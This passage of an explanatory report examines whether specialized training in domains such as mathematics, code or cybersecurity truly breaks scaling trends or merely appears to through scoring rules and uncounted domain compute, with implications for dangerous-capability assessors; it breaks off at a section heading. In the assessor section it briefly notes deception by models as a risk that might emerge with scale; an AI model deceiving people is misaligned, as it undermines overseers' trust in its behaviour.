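# Gains from specialized AI training: real departures from trend or effects of measurement

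## Trends, specialized training and two ways to be off-trend

Specialized training focuses a language model on one domain, such as mathematics, computer code or cybersecurity. A model with a lot of this training can score far higher in that domain than expected from its size or release year. Researchers disagree about the cause of such gains, which may be the way a test awards points, training effort that the usual charts leave out, or a real threshold that the model has crossed. The answer matters most to the people who test AI models for dangerous capabilities, because they must decide how soon to test again.

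### Loss, compute and accuracy

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, units that are often a little shorter than words. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den" but leaves "beautiful" in one piece. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model processes trillions of tokens, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The cross-entropy loss is the negative log-likelihood averaged over many tokens, so a lower loss is better. A model that gave the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and a model that gave it a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6.

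Loss falls very regularly as developers spend more compute. They count compute in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations in a training run, and estimate it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable weights of the network) times the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found a power law: when model size and data suit the budget,

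L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C is the compute and C₀ a constant. Anywhere on this curve, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The curve cannot run on to zero, because text is partly unpredictable, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper behind the model Chinchilla, therefore added a floor:

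L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. E is about 1.69 in the fit that van Duijn and colleagues quote.

A trend is a line that researchers fit to earlier systems, relating performance to compute, general ability or time. When a new model departs from the trend, the line itself may be inaccurate. Even the trend in loss is only an observed regularity. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says that why cross-entropy follows a power law remains unclear, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse the further they extrapolate beyond the runs used to fit it.

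Accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, is even less smooth. Loss is averaged over a huge body of text (Kaplan and colleagues held back 660 million tokens for testing), so chance variations cancel out. A benchmark may have only a few hundred questions, and each answer may depend on a few tokens. A thresholded metric such as exact match gives no credit for an answer that is almost right. Guessing also earns 25% on four-option questions, and a model may learn a good deal before its score leaves that level.

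### The 2022 definition of emergent abilities

The dispute over sudden gains starts with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Performance stays near chance up to some critical scale and then climbs well above chance. One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, but did not rise until about 10²³ FLOP.

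The paper has been cited more than 5,500 times, according to *Emergence* (2025). The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) treats the paper's definition as the one most used in the academic literature and notes that Wei and colleagues catalogued 137 emergent abilities.

Wei and colleagues also expressed reservations that are less often repeated. They wrote that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better data could make it appear at a smaller scale. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of benchmarks, the biggest LaMDA and GPT-3 models (137 and 175 billion parameters) performed near chance, while Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters, and less training compute, did better than chance. PaLM's training data held more code and more languages than LaMDA's. Its architecture also differed, and retraining the models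 with one difference at a time was too expensive, so the cause remained unknown. But if the makeup of the training data can lower the scale at which an ability appears, then total scale is the wrong variable to plot performance against, or at least not the only one.

### How developers specialize a model, and what it costs

A developer can specialize a model during pretraining by raising the mixing ratio, the share of the training data that comes from the domain. In continued pretraining, which many developers call mid-training, the model keeps training on next-token prediction after the general run ends, but on text chosen largely from the domain. Fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of worked examples, such as mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions. Reinforcement learning needs no worked solutions. The model attempts a task, a program checks the outcome (whether the final number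 is correct or the code passes its tests), and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

Post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) has usually taken little compute compared with pretraining. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 GPU hours for pretraining and 5,000 for post-training, about 0.2% of the total. That figure may understate the effort, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used the stage to transfer reasoning ability from its separate R1 models, which also took compute to train. Until about September 2024, most language models used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The proportions were similar for the first "reasoning models", which were trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. The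 Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* put their reasoning stages at 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, when the largest training runs exceeded 10²⁶.

Training that used little compute could still have large effects. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* describes how OpenAI's o1, the first of these models, did far better on mathematics and science benchmarks than its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, without much more training compute.

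The proportions are changing, though. In 2025 Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, which would soon make it a large part of the budget. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) still gives pretraining the largest share, and in that model the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the budget and then falls. These results don't settle how frontier developers divide their compute or how they should, but both make it hard to keep treating post-training compute as negligible.

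### Three horizontal axes

Whether a specialized model is off-trend depends on the variable on the x-axis, which is usually total training compute, compute used for training in the domain, or calendar time. For example, suppose that 1% of the training compute for each of models A to D goes to cybersecurity, compared with 10% for model S, and that all five take the same cybersecurity test.

| Model | Release | Total compute (FLOP) | Domain compute (FLOP) | Score |
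|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2023 | 10²³ | 10²¹ | 30 |
| B | January 2024 | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 40 |
| C | January 2025 | 10²⁵ | 10²³ | 50 |
| S | July 2025 | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 50 |
| D | January 2026 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ | 60 |

From A to D, the score rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and also with each year. S matches B in total compute, where the line gives 40, so S is 10 points above trend. It matches C in domain compute, which puts it exactly on the line. The trend by date gives 55 for July 2025, so S is 5 points below it.

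Without S, the two compute axes would be indistinguishable. If every developer gives the domain 1% of its compute, domain compute is total compute divided by a hundred, and any line that fits one fits the other. The line from A to D therefore mixes the effects of cybersecurity training and general training, since C had more cybersecurity text than A and also more of everything else. The example assumes that S falls on the domain line, but a real specialized model with modest general training might well fall below it.

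OpenAI's GPT-5 is a real case of the same kind. Epoch AI judges that it likely took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search. GPT-5 is therefore above the trend line on a plot of performance against total training compute, while a plot against release date shows a newer model beating an older one. Epoch AI explains the result by where the compute went, saying that OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model.

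Each axis has practical drawbacks. Release dates are public, but a trend over time combines the effects of more compute, better algorithms and better data. For many commercial models, outsiders can only estimate total compute. Domain compute is the hardest to obtain, and it needs a common unit for quite different kinds of training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers one. It adds up the passes through the network that reinforcement learning requires, including those that generate the attempts, and converts the sum into the number of mid-training tokens that would use the same compute. Even with a common unit, if a large model writes practice problems for a small one, it is unclear whether the large model's training should count toward the small model's domain compute.

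Wei and colleagues also plotted scores on MMLU, a test spanning 57 subjects, against how well each model predicted Wikipedia text, which they used as a measure of general ability. For the two model families they compared, the curve looked much like the one against compute. This was because text prediction improved as compute increased, though they warned that the two might not always rise together.

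### Jumps, offsets and surprises

An offset is the gap between a specially trained model and the trend of models without that training, at the same compute or date. S has an offset of 10 points on total compute. A jump is a sudden rise in performance over a small change in scale, data or training time. The table cannot show whether S had a jump, which would require testing checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Successive scores of 40, 43, 45, 48 and 50 during training on the cybersecurity data would mean S improved without a jump, while scores of 40, 40, 41, 41 and 50 would mean it jumped at the last checkpoint. The offset would be the same in both cases.

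PaLM's lead on those 14 BIG-Bench tasks is an offset because it did better than models with more compute, but the comparison doesn't show how suddenly its performance improved. An offset can also be limited to some abilities. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) claims parity with GPT-5 on reasoning benchmarks but acknowledges that the model's general knowledge trails that of the leading proprietary models because it had less total training compute. The GPT-3 arithmetic result is a jump without an offset. It happened within one family of models with the same kind of training, so there was no separate trend for the larger models to rise above.

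The choice of axis can also create an apparent jump. If a developer releases two models six months apart and the later one used a hundred times as much compute, a chart of performance against date shows a leap, while a chart of performance against compute may show steady progress.

A surprise is a gain that nobody forecast. It depends on what people expected and can occur with or without a jump or an offset. One example comes from Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective. PaLM later beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without the architectural change they had proposed. The rise spans a roughly tenfold step in compute, which is too wide to show how abrupt the change was, though Wei and colleagues call it a jump. In the invented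 example, S would surprise an outsider who knew only its total compute, but would hardly surprise its own developer, who had chosen to spend 10% on cybersecurity.

### Three readings of a leap

One explanation for off-trend results is the scoring rule. If a test gives credit only when every token of a long answer is correct, small, steady gains in per-token accuracy don't show in the score until the model gets whole answers right. van Duijn and colleagues trace this argument to a 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, who called emergent abilities a possible mirage of the metric. Wei and colleagues had already found supporting evidence: on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, cross-entropy loss improved at model sizes where the usual scores were still near chance. They did not think the scoring rule explained everything, since abrupt gains also appeared in classification tasks, which don't require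 long answers. The scoring rule explains jumps better than offsets, because a model that has really learned more about the domain should still be ahead on a continuous metric.

According to the second reading, the leap comes from domain training that nobody counted. The specialized model looks exceptional because the chart shows its total compute but not how much of it went to the domain. If the model is placed at its true position on the domain axis, the gap should shrink or close, as it does for S. Researchers can also express the gap as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which ordinary training compute would have to grow to match it. This reading explains offsets well, but it does not by itself explain a jump, since a steady supply of domain data could just as well produce steady improvement. It also depends on how domain training is counted, because anyone who can decide afterward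 what counts can bring almost any model back to the trend line.

The remaining possibility is that the model has crossed a real threshold, and that the break from trend would persist under a continuous metric and a full count of domain training. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a clear small-scale example, a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. Wei and colleagues had suggested that reasoning problems with many sequential steps may likewise need deeper networks. Specialized training seldom adds layers, so its threshold would have to lie in the data or the training itself. Wei and colleagues also cite work in which a model learned a grammatical rule once examples of it became frequent enough, with size and compute unchanged.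 Berti and colleagues set a stricter standard for emergence, which requires researchers to find a compact mechanism inside the network that explains the new ability. Most of the 137 catalogued abilities have never been tested this way.

### Why the difference matters to an assessor

People who assess dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, rely on a safety margin, which is the gap between a model's measured ability and the level at which its developer must have stronger safeguards. The margin has to last until the next assessment. Suppose an assessor has tested model B and will test again only when total compute has grown fourfold. Model S has the same total compute as B, so it doesn't trigger a new test, even though it scores as high as model C, which has ten times as much compute.

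If uncounted domain training explains the gain, the assessor can correct the rule by tracking domain compute, which is ten times higher in S than in B. If the scoring rule explains it, the assessor needs a finer measure, such as a continuous metric, which would have shown the ability improving while the pass rate stayed flat. A real threshold is the hardest case, because neither correction gives much warning and the last score before the break is of little use in predicting the next one. Wei and colleagues raised this worry in 2022, writing that risks, like abilities, might emerge with scale, and listed inadvertent deception as a possible example.

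A leap in scores can matter in practice even if it is due entirely to the scoring rule. An intrusion that takes twenty correct steps fails if the model gets only nineteen right, so the all-or-nothing score may be the closest measure of harm. The continuous metric then shows how near the model is to completing the attack.

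## The case that the scoring rule makes the leap

Simple algebra is enough for a scoring rule to make steady improvement look like a leap. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) accept that the published charts show sharp rises. They argue that the sharpness comes mainly from the researcher's choice of metric, and secondarily from tests with too few questions to detect the weak abilities of small models.

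### From a smooth loss to a sharp score

Suppose that a model's per-token loss on the answers to some task falls as a power law in its number of parameters, N:

loss(N) = (N / c)^α

where c is a constant and α is negative. Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration, and any smooth decline would serve. Since loss is a negative logarithm, the probability of the correct token is

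p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

Exact match gives credit for an answer of L tokens only if every token is right. If mistakes at different positions are independent of one another, the chance of that is

exact match(N) ≈ p(N)^L = exp(−L × loss(N))

For an answer of 50 tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Per-token accuracy | Per-token loss | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 5 | 0.5% |
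| 0.95 | 0.051 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.5 | 60% |

The first five points of per-token accuracy add about 7 points to the exact-match score, and the next four add about 53. For an answer of L tokens, the score stays near zero while the loss is well above 1/L and reaches 37% when the loss equals 1/L. Longer answers therefore need a lower loss before the score rises. A five-token answer reaches 37% at a loss of 0.2, while a fifty-token answer needs a loss of 0.02, which requires a much better model. Two tasks with answers of different lengths can therefore appear to "emerge" at different scales even though the model improves at the same rate on both.

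Small tests make the rise look even sharper. On a test of 200 questions, the model in the top row would get about one right on average, and roughly one time in three it would get none. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 would succeed about once in 70,000 questions, so it would score zero on almost any benchmark. Gaps between model sizes have a similar effect, because even a gentle curve looks like a step when there are no points in the middle. Schaeffer and colleagues could query four GPT-3 models, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

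Suppose a developer trains a model heavily on one domain and its per-token accuracy there rises from 0.95 to 0.99. If accuracy rises by 0.01 between checkpoints, the exact-match scores are 8%, 13%, 22%, 36% and 60%. Each gain is larger than the last, although the per-token gains are equal. An assessor who sees only the first and last checkpoints will see a leap of 53 points, which will look more remarkable if the previous generation of general models had moved from 0.5% to 8%.

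### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on GPT-3 models ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Each prompt gave two worked examples and asked the model to multiply a pair of two-digit numbers or add a pair of four-digit numbers. When only exact matches counted as correct, performance on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. The improvement became gradual, and only the scoring could account for the difference because the outputs had not changed.

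They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts, and the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length.

Berti and colleagues call another arithmetic result, on three-digit addition, a striking example of a sudden breakthrough. Accuracy was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If each answer is four tokens long, we can run the formula backward by taking the fourth root of each score, which gives per-token accuracies of about 32%, 53% and 95%. For each tenfold increase in size, exact match rises by about 21 points over the first interval and 64 over the second, while per-token accuracy rises by about 64 and then 37, so it no longer accelerates. Three data points and a guessed answer length prove little,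 but they show how much of the leap the scoring rule could account for.

For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had labeled by hand, more than 92% appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option, and none otherwise. The score therefore jumps when the correct option becomes the most probable one, which could account for the abrupt gains that Wei and colleagues had found on classification tasks.

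The 92% could partly reflect how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that the benchmark often scores one task in several ways, so the absence of jumps under the other metrics is informative. Berti and colleagues also object to the automated count behind the figure of five. It included only cases with an emergence score above 100, where the score is the total change across a model family divided by the typical change from one model to the next. Most people would see a jump in four models with accuracies of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, but these would score only 8.5, a problem the hand-labeled list avoids.

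Schaeffer and colleagues could check Google's LaMDA models more directly because BIG-Bench had kept the models' outputs. When they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which uses the squared error of the model's probabilities, LaMDA's jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues count only three tasks in that check, and other researchers have since found jumps that remain under the Brier score.

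In the last experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose. They chose vision because they knew of no reports of abrupt gains there. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff, an "ability" to reconstruct images suddenly appeared. Networks that classified handwritten characters and digits also seemed to improve abruptly when they had to classify a whole set of images correctly to get any credit.

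These experiments show that a scoring rule alone can produce a jump. Whether one produced a particular published jump is a separate question, and Schaeffer and his coauthors say explicitly that they are not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage exists only because of the programmers' choice of metric.

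### Objections to the replacement metrics

Token edit distance is a questionable measure of arithmetic. Berti and colleagues imagine a model that answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724. Only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also note that the chart of GPT-3's accuracy on the larger test has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks no steeper than one from 0.1% to 1%. The extra questions showed that small models had some ability, but they did not remove the large final gain in accuracy.

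A stronger objection is that some jumps remain when models get partial credit. Berti and colleagues list four tasks where this happens, including French-to-English translation. The translation result is weak evidence because it used BLEU, a metric that is itself abrupt. BLEU compares runs of up to four words with a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a three-word sentence that matches its reference perfectly but scores zero because it contains no run of four words.

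Transcription into phonetic symbols is a better counterexample. Wei points out in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the cross-entropy loss itself has a large kink on this task. The derivation assumes that loss falls smoothly, so it doesn't apply here. Wei also cites tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply. A steadily rising p cannot produce a dip in p^L, although a multiple-choice score can dip if the model's probability on a wrong option grows faster than its probability on the right one.

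The critique has changed what researchers offer as evidence of a break from trend. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) calls the critique foundational and looks for discontinuities in continuous measurements, such as the length and variety of the words a model produces, rather than in task accuracy.

### Measuring success rates too small to see

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept the all-or-nothing metric and made the measurement finer. They objected that a smooth substitute metric does not explain why exact match, which is what people want to know about, suddenly rises. Their method, PassUntil, has a model answer the same question repeatedly until one or two answers pass. The estimated success rate is passes divided by attempts. With a limit of about 100,000 attempts per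 question, it can detect abilities that an ordinary test would record as zero.

The exact-match formula can be tested against these rates. If the success rate is exp(−cN^−α), where c and α are now positive constants, then plotting log(−log(success rate)) against log N gives a straight line. Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, ranging from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, on different data. They tested the models on writing code, reasoning about dates and guessing films from emoji, which is a standard example of an emergent ability. All three tasks gave nearly straight lines.

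They then used the models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the largest one. Their best prediction was a success rate of 5.987% on the coding benchmark HumanEval, where the actual rate was 5.990%. This is the result in the paper's abstract. The same method's other three predictions missed by about 3% on HumanEval in the second series, 2% on dates and 19% on emoji films, as a proportion of the true rate. The target model was only 1.6 times as large as the largest model in the fit, and predicting a model a hundred times larger would be much harder.

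Hu and colleagues also examined eight tasks that ask a model to pick up deliberately unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. On five of them, success grew faster than the formula predicts, and the growth sped up as the models got larger. On the other three, the smallest models failed so often that there were too few usable data points. The evidence is limited, with only 20 questions per task, but it complicates both sides of the dispute. The curves were smooth, so no ability appeared suddenly, yet a forecast from the small models would have been too low.

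Hu and colleagues prove that if each step of a task follows the scaling formula but some steps improve faster than others, growth in overall success slows down relative to the formula. The easy steps drive the early gains, and the slowest step holds back the later ones. Having many steps therefore doesn't explain gains that outpace the formula. The researchers propose instead that a model contains several internal circuits that can each solve the task, and that the fastest-improving one eventually takes over. A curve with two circuits fit the data better, but it had twice as many adjustable parameters, and they describe their test of the idea as superficial.

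### Mistakes that depend on one another

The formula p^L assumes that mistakes are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is false. The resulting error can be large. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.95 on 50-token answers would have an exact-match score of 8% if its mistakes were independent. If the mistakes were all in one answer out of ten, with half the tokens in those answers wrong, the per-token accuracy would still be 0.95 but the exact-match score would be 90%. If every answer contained two or three mistakes, the score would be zero.

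The approximation worked in the GPT-3 experiment, where answers had at most five digits, but long reasoning is different. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) notes that one wrong step in a chain of reasoning can throw the model off completely, which makes later mistakes more likely. A model that checks its work may instead correct a mistake before it causes others.

Specialized training could change this pattern as well as the average. For example, a model might usually fail a type of mathematics problem because it picks the wrong method in the first line. If training on similar problems taught it to pick the right one, whole answers would become correct at once. The probability of picking the right method might have risen gradually, but an average over all the tokens would barely change, because most of them were routine algebra that the model could already do. A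 continuous metric can reveal this kind of gradual improvement only if it gives weight to the tokens that decide the outcome.

Hu and colleagues also point out that many problems have several correct solutions, so a model can give a low probability to the reference solution while often finding another correct one. Researchers then have to measure the pass rate by running the model, because they can't calculate it from the loss on the reference solution alone.

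### Tasks with thresholds in the world

Wei's main reply to the mirage argument is that people often care about exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and a weak measure of whether the model can add.

Windows on Theory compares the situation to an athlete training to clear a one-meter hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises steeply around one meter. That steep rise reflects a real threshold, the height of the hurdle. Many dangerous tasks also have a real threshold, because an exploit runs or crashes and a synthesis yields the compound or fails. An all-or-nothing score on these tasks records a threshold that would exist without the test.

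Schaeffer and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences. They advise forecasting with continuous metrics where possible and, if only an all-or-nothing metric will do, gathering enough data to measure low success rates accurately. This advice is compatible with a real threshold, because a task can have a fixed standard for success while a continuous metric shows when a model is close to meeting it.

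It is less clear whether assessors can measure anything similar for a real task. Wei accepts that a smooth substitute would be very significant if it could predict the all-or-nothing score, but when he wrote, he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. The PassUntil results provide such evidence for models of up to 2.4 billion parameters. Windows on Theory raises the more basic problem that people often don't know how to divide a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved it. An assessor can give partial credit for a known intrusion route with twenty steps, but has no list of steps to score if a model might succeed by a route that no one has thought of.

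The number of attempts also affects how sharp the threshold is in practice. If an attacker can try repeatedly without being caught, a model that succeeds on 0.5% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent tries. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k tries pass@k. A benchmark that allows one attempt per question would make the same model look almost harmless. The single-attempt score is closer to the real risk when the first failure raises an alarm.

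### Equal loss, different ability

The argument also depends on measuring loss on the right text. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) further trained Llama 2, a mostly English model from Meta, on Basque, Arabic and Indonesian. They made two versions for each language, one trained only on the new language and the other on a mix that included 20% English. They measured each version's perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, on held-out text in the new language, and its accuracy on multiple-choice tests in that language.

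| Model | Perplexity on Basque | Accuracy on Basque tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, before Basque training | 23.64 | 27.4% |
| Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.1% |
| Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, before Basque training | 13.66 | 29.5% |
| Basque and English | 2.82 | 42.5% |
| Basque only | 2.79 | 35.2% |

Both versions of the 7-billion-parameter model learned to predict Basque text about equally well, but the Basque-only version barely improved on the tests. With 13 billion parameters, the Basque-only version had slightly lower perplexity but scored 7 points worse. The two versions of Llama 3.1, which was already fairly good at Basque before the extra training, differed by less than a point.

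The accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter version with English also jumped during specialized training, rising 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000 of a 10,000-step run. Its perplexity curve looked much like that of the Basque-only version, whose accuracy never rose sharply. An observer could not have predicted from loss on ordinary Basque text which of the two was about to improve.

Elhady and colleagues traced the difference to in-context learning, the ability to infer a task from a few examples in the prompt. They built a language-free test that gives the model lists of numbers or letters and requires it to work out a rule, such as that the answer is always the largest. The Basque-only model's score on this test fell almost to zero in the first few training steps and recovered only partly. Its weights changed more in the first ten steps than the other version's did in the entire run. When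 the researchers included English for only the first 10% of training, the 7-billion-parameter model did as well on the Basque tests as it did with English throughout.

This result is compatible with the scoring-rule account, even though a continuous metric missed a large difference in ability. That metric was computed on general Basque text, while the derivation by Schaeffer and colleagues concerns the probability of the correct answer to the task itself. When Elhady and colleagues measured perplexity on the answers to the test questions, with the same prompts, the damage appeared within the first few steps of Basque-only training, long before the two versions' accuracies separated at around step 3,000. In the version with English, the gap between right and wrong answers also began to open early. A continuous metric could therefore have given early warning if it had been computed on the task.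 For assessors, a low and steady validation loss on domain text, the figure that developers are most likely to have, is no evidence that an ability is standing still.

### Why an offset survives a change of metric

The scoring rule explains much less about offsets. Suppose that a general model has a per-token accuracy of 0.95 in some domain, and that a specialized model with the same total compute reaches 0.99. On 50-token answers, the specialized model leads by 53 points under exact match. Its lead in per-token accuracy is only four points, though it makes a fifth as many mistakes. In the derivation, every one of these scores improves as p improves, so switching between them can change the size of the lead but cannot eliminate it.

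The gap measured in training compute is also the same for exact match, edit distance and loss, because the general model catches up on all three when its p reaches 0.99. Suppose, for illustration, that loss on the task halves with each tenfold increase in ordinary training compute. The general model would then need about 220 times as much compute to cut its loss from 0.051 to 0.010.

There are exceptions, since real metrics sometimes measure different things. If specialized training mainly teaches a model to put its answers in the format that a test expects, its lead may vanish under a scorer that accepts any format, and the scoring rule then explains the offset. The scoring rule cannot explain the lead of a specialized model that also gives higher probability to correct answers, or that still scores higher when the scorer ignores format. Similarly, the metric does not easily explain PaLM's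 lead over larger models on those 14 BIG-Bench tasks, because all the models faced the same tasks.

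## The case that uncounted domain training makes the leap

When a specialized model keeps its lead under every scoring rule, the lead may result from the choice of horizontal axis. A chart against total compute counts a token of celebrity news the same as a token of worked algebra, although the algebra raises a mathematics score far more. Correcting the chart requires knowing how much general training has the same effect as a given amount of domain training, and researchers have measured this for a few domains.

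### What English text is worth in Python

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the rate between English text and Python code. They trained transformers of many sizes, some on Python alone and some on English first and Python afterward, and recorded each model's loss on Python code that they had held back. For each model that had started on English, they worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss without any English. They called this amount the effective data transferred. As long as Python was scarce, it followed a power law:

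D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

Here D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the amount of Python in the fine-tuning data, both in characters. N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. For transfer from English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters trained on 300,000 characters of Python, N^0.38 is about 774 and D_F^0.18 is about 9.7, so D_T is 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or roughly 140 million characters. By this estimate, training on English helped the model as much as about 470 times the Python it saw would have. Hernandez and colleagues estimated about 1,000 times for the same case from their measured curves, so the formula can be off by a factor of two at a single point, even though it fits well across four orders of magnitude in model size. With ten times as much Python, D_T grows only 1.5-fold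 and the multiple falls to about 72.

Because α is so small, the first small amounts of domain data are unusually valuable. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated to a model the size of GPT-3 and estimated that training on English alone is worth about 370 million characters of Python, and that adding 300 characters of real Python multiplies this by 2.8. By the same formula, the next 300 characters add only 13%. On a chart with a linear axis for domain data, this would look like a leap at the left edge followed by a plateau, even though the formula has no break. The researchers call the estimate speculative because it extends the fit by two orders of magnitude in model size and five in data.

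General training sets also contain domain data that nobody put there on purpose. Before any fine-tuning, the larger English models predicted Python about as well as models trained from scratch on a Python dataset 0.3% the size of the English one. Stray Python in the English text could have explained this, so the researchers added a known 0.3% of Python. If stray code had been the whole explanation, the effective Python data would have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold, and they concluded that most of the original effect was real transfer from English. The experiment also shows that adding domain data can have a large effect even when the amount is too small to notice on a chart of total compute.

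Data from related domains makes the count harder. When half of the pretraining data was code in languages other than Python, the estimate for a model of GPT-3's size rose from 370 million characters to 4.1 billion. Anyone counting a model's Python training therefore has to decide what fraction of a Python character each character of Java should count as.

The law covers only next-token prediction on one pair of domains. It does not hold when domain data is plentiful. In that case, pretraining on English harmed the smallest models, which never caught up with models trained on Python alone, an effect Hernandez and colleagues call ossification. A frontier model trained on a very large amount of code or mathematics may well fall outside the range where the law holds.

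### Domains that general training barely reaches

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, asked how much general pretraining could ever achieve in a domain. He took 15 checkpoints of a model with 2.8 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open research models, and fine-tuned them on small amounts of text from five sources. His formula for the loss in the domain is

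L(p, f) = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

where p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is the loss that no amount of training removes. (The exponents are not those of Hernandez and colleagues.) As p grows without limit, the term with A vanishes and G remains. Barnett calls G the transfer gap. If it is large, more general training hardly helps, and progress depends on domain data.

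The table gives estimates from the fitted values for the last checkpoint, after 143,000 steps. It shows what share of the removable loss (everything above E) would disappear if pretraining continued forever, and what share would if the fine-tuning data only doubled.

| Fine-tuning text | Transfer gap G | Unlimited pretraining removes | Doubling the domain data removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 20% | 4% |
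| Enron company emails | 0.60 | 18% | 10% |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 7% | 8% |
| Invented encyclopedia | 2.57 | 2% | 8% |
| House cat genome | 0.55 | 2% | 15% |

General training can still improve a model's performance on mathematics papers considerably, so a trend line against total compute would slope upward and a specialized model would be modestly above it. For the encyclopedia of a fictional world, the trend line would be nearly flat, and training on even a little domain text would put a model far above it without any break in the underlying law.

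The gap, G, depends on more than the distance between domains. The cat genome is nothing like English but has a small G. Barnett attributes this to the genome's high irreducible loss, meaning there is little structure for a model to learn. He also studied only one model size and warns that another formula might fit better. Both transfer studies measure loss, so they cannot show whether the same accounting works for benchmark scores.

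### Giving every model the same preparation

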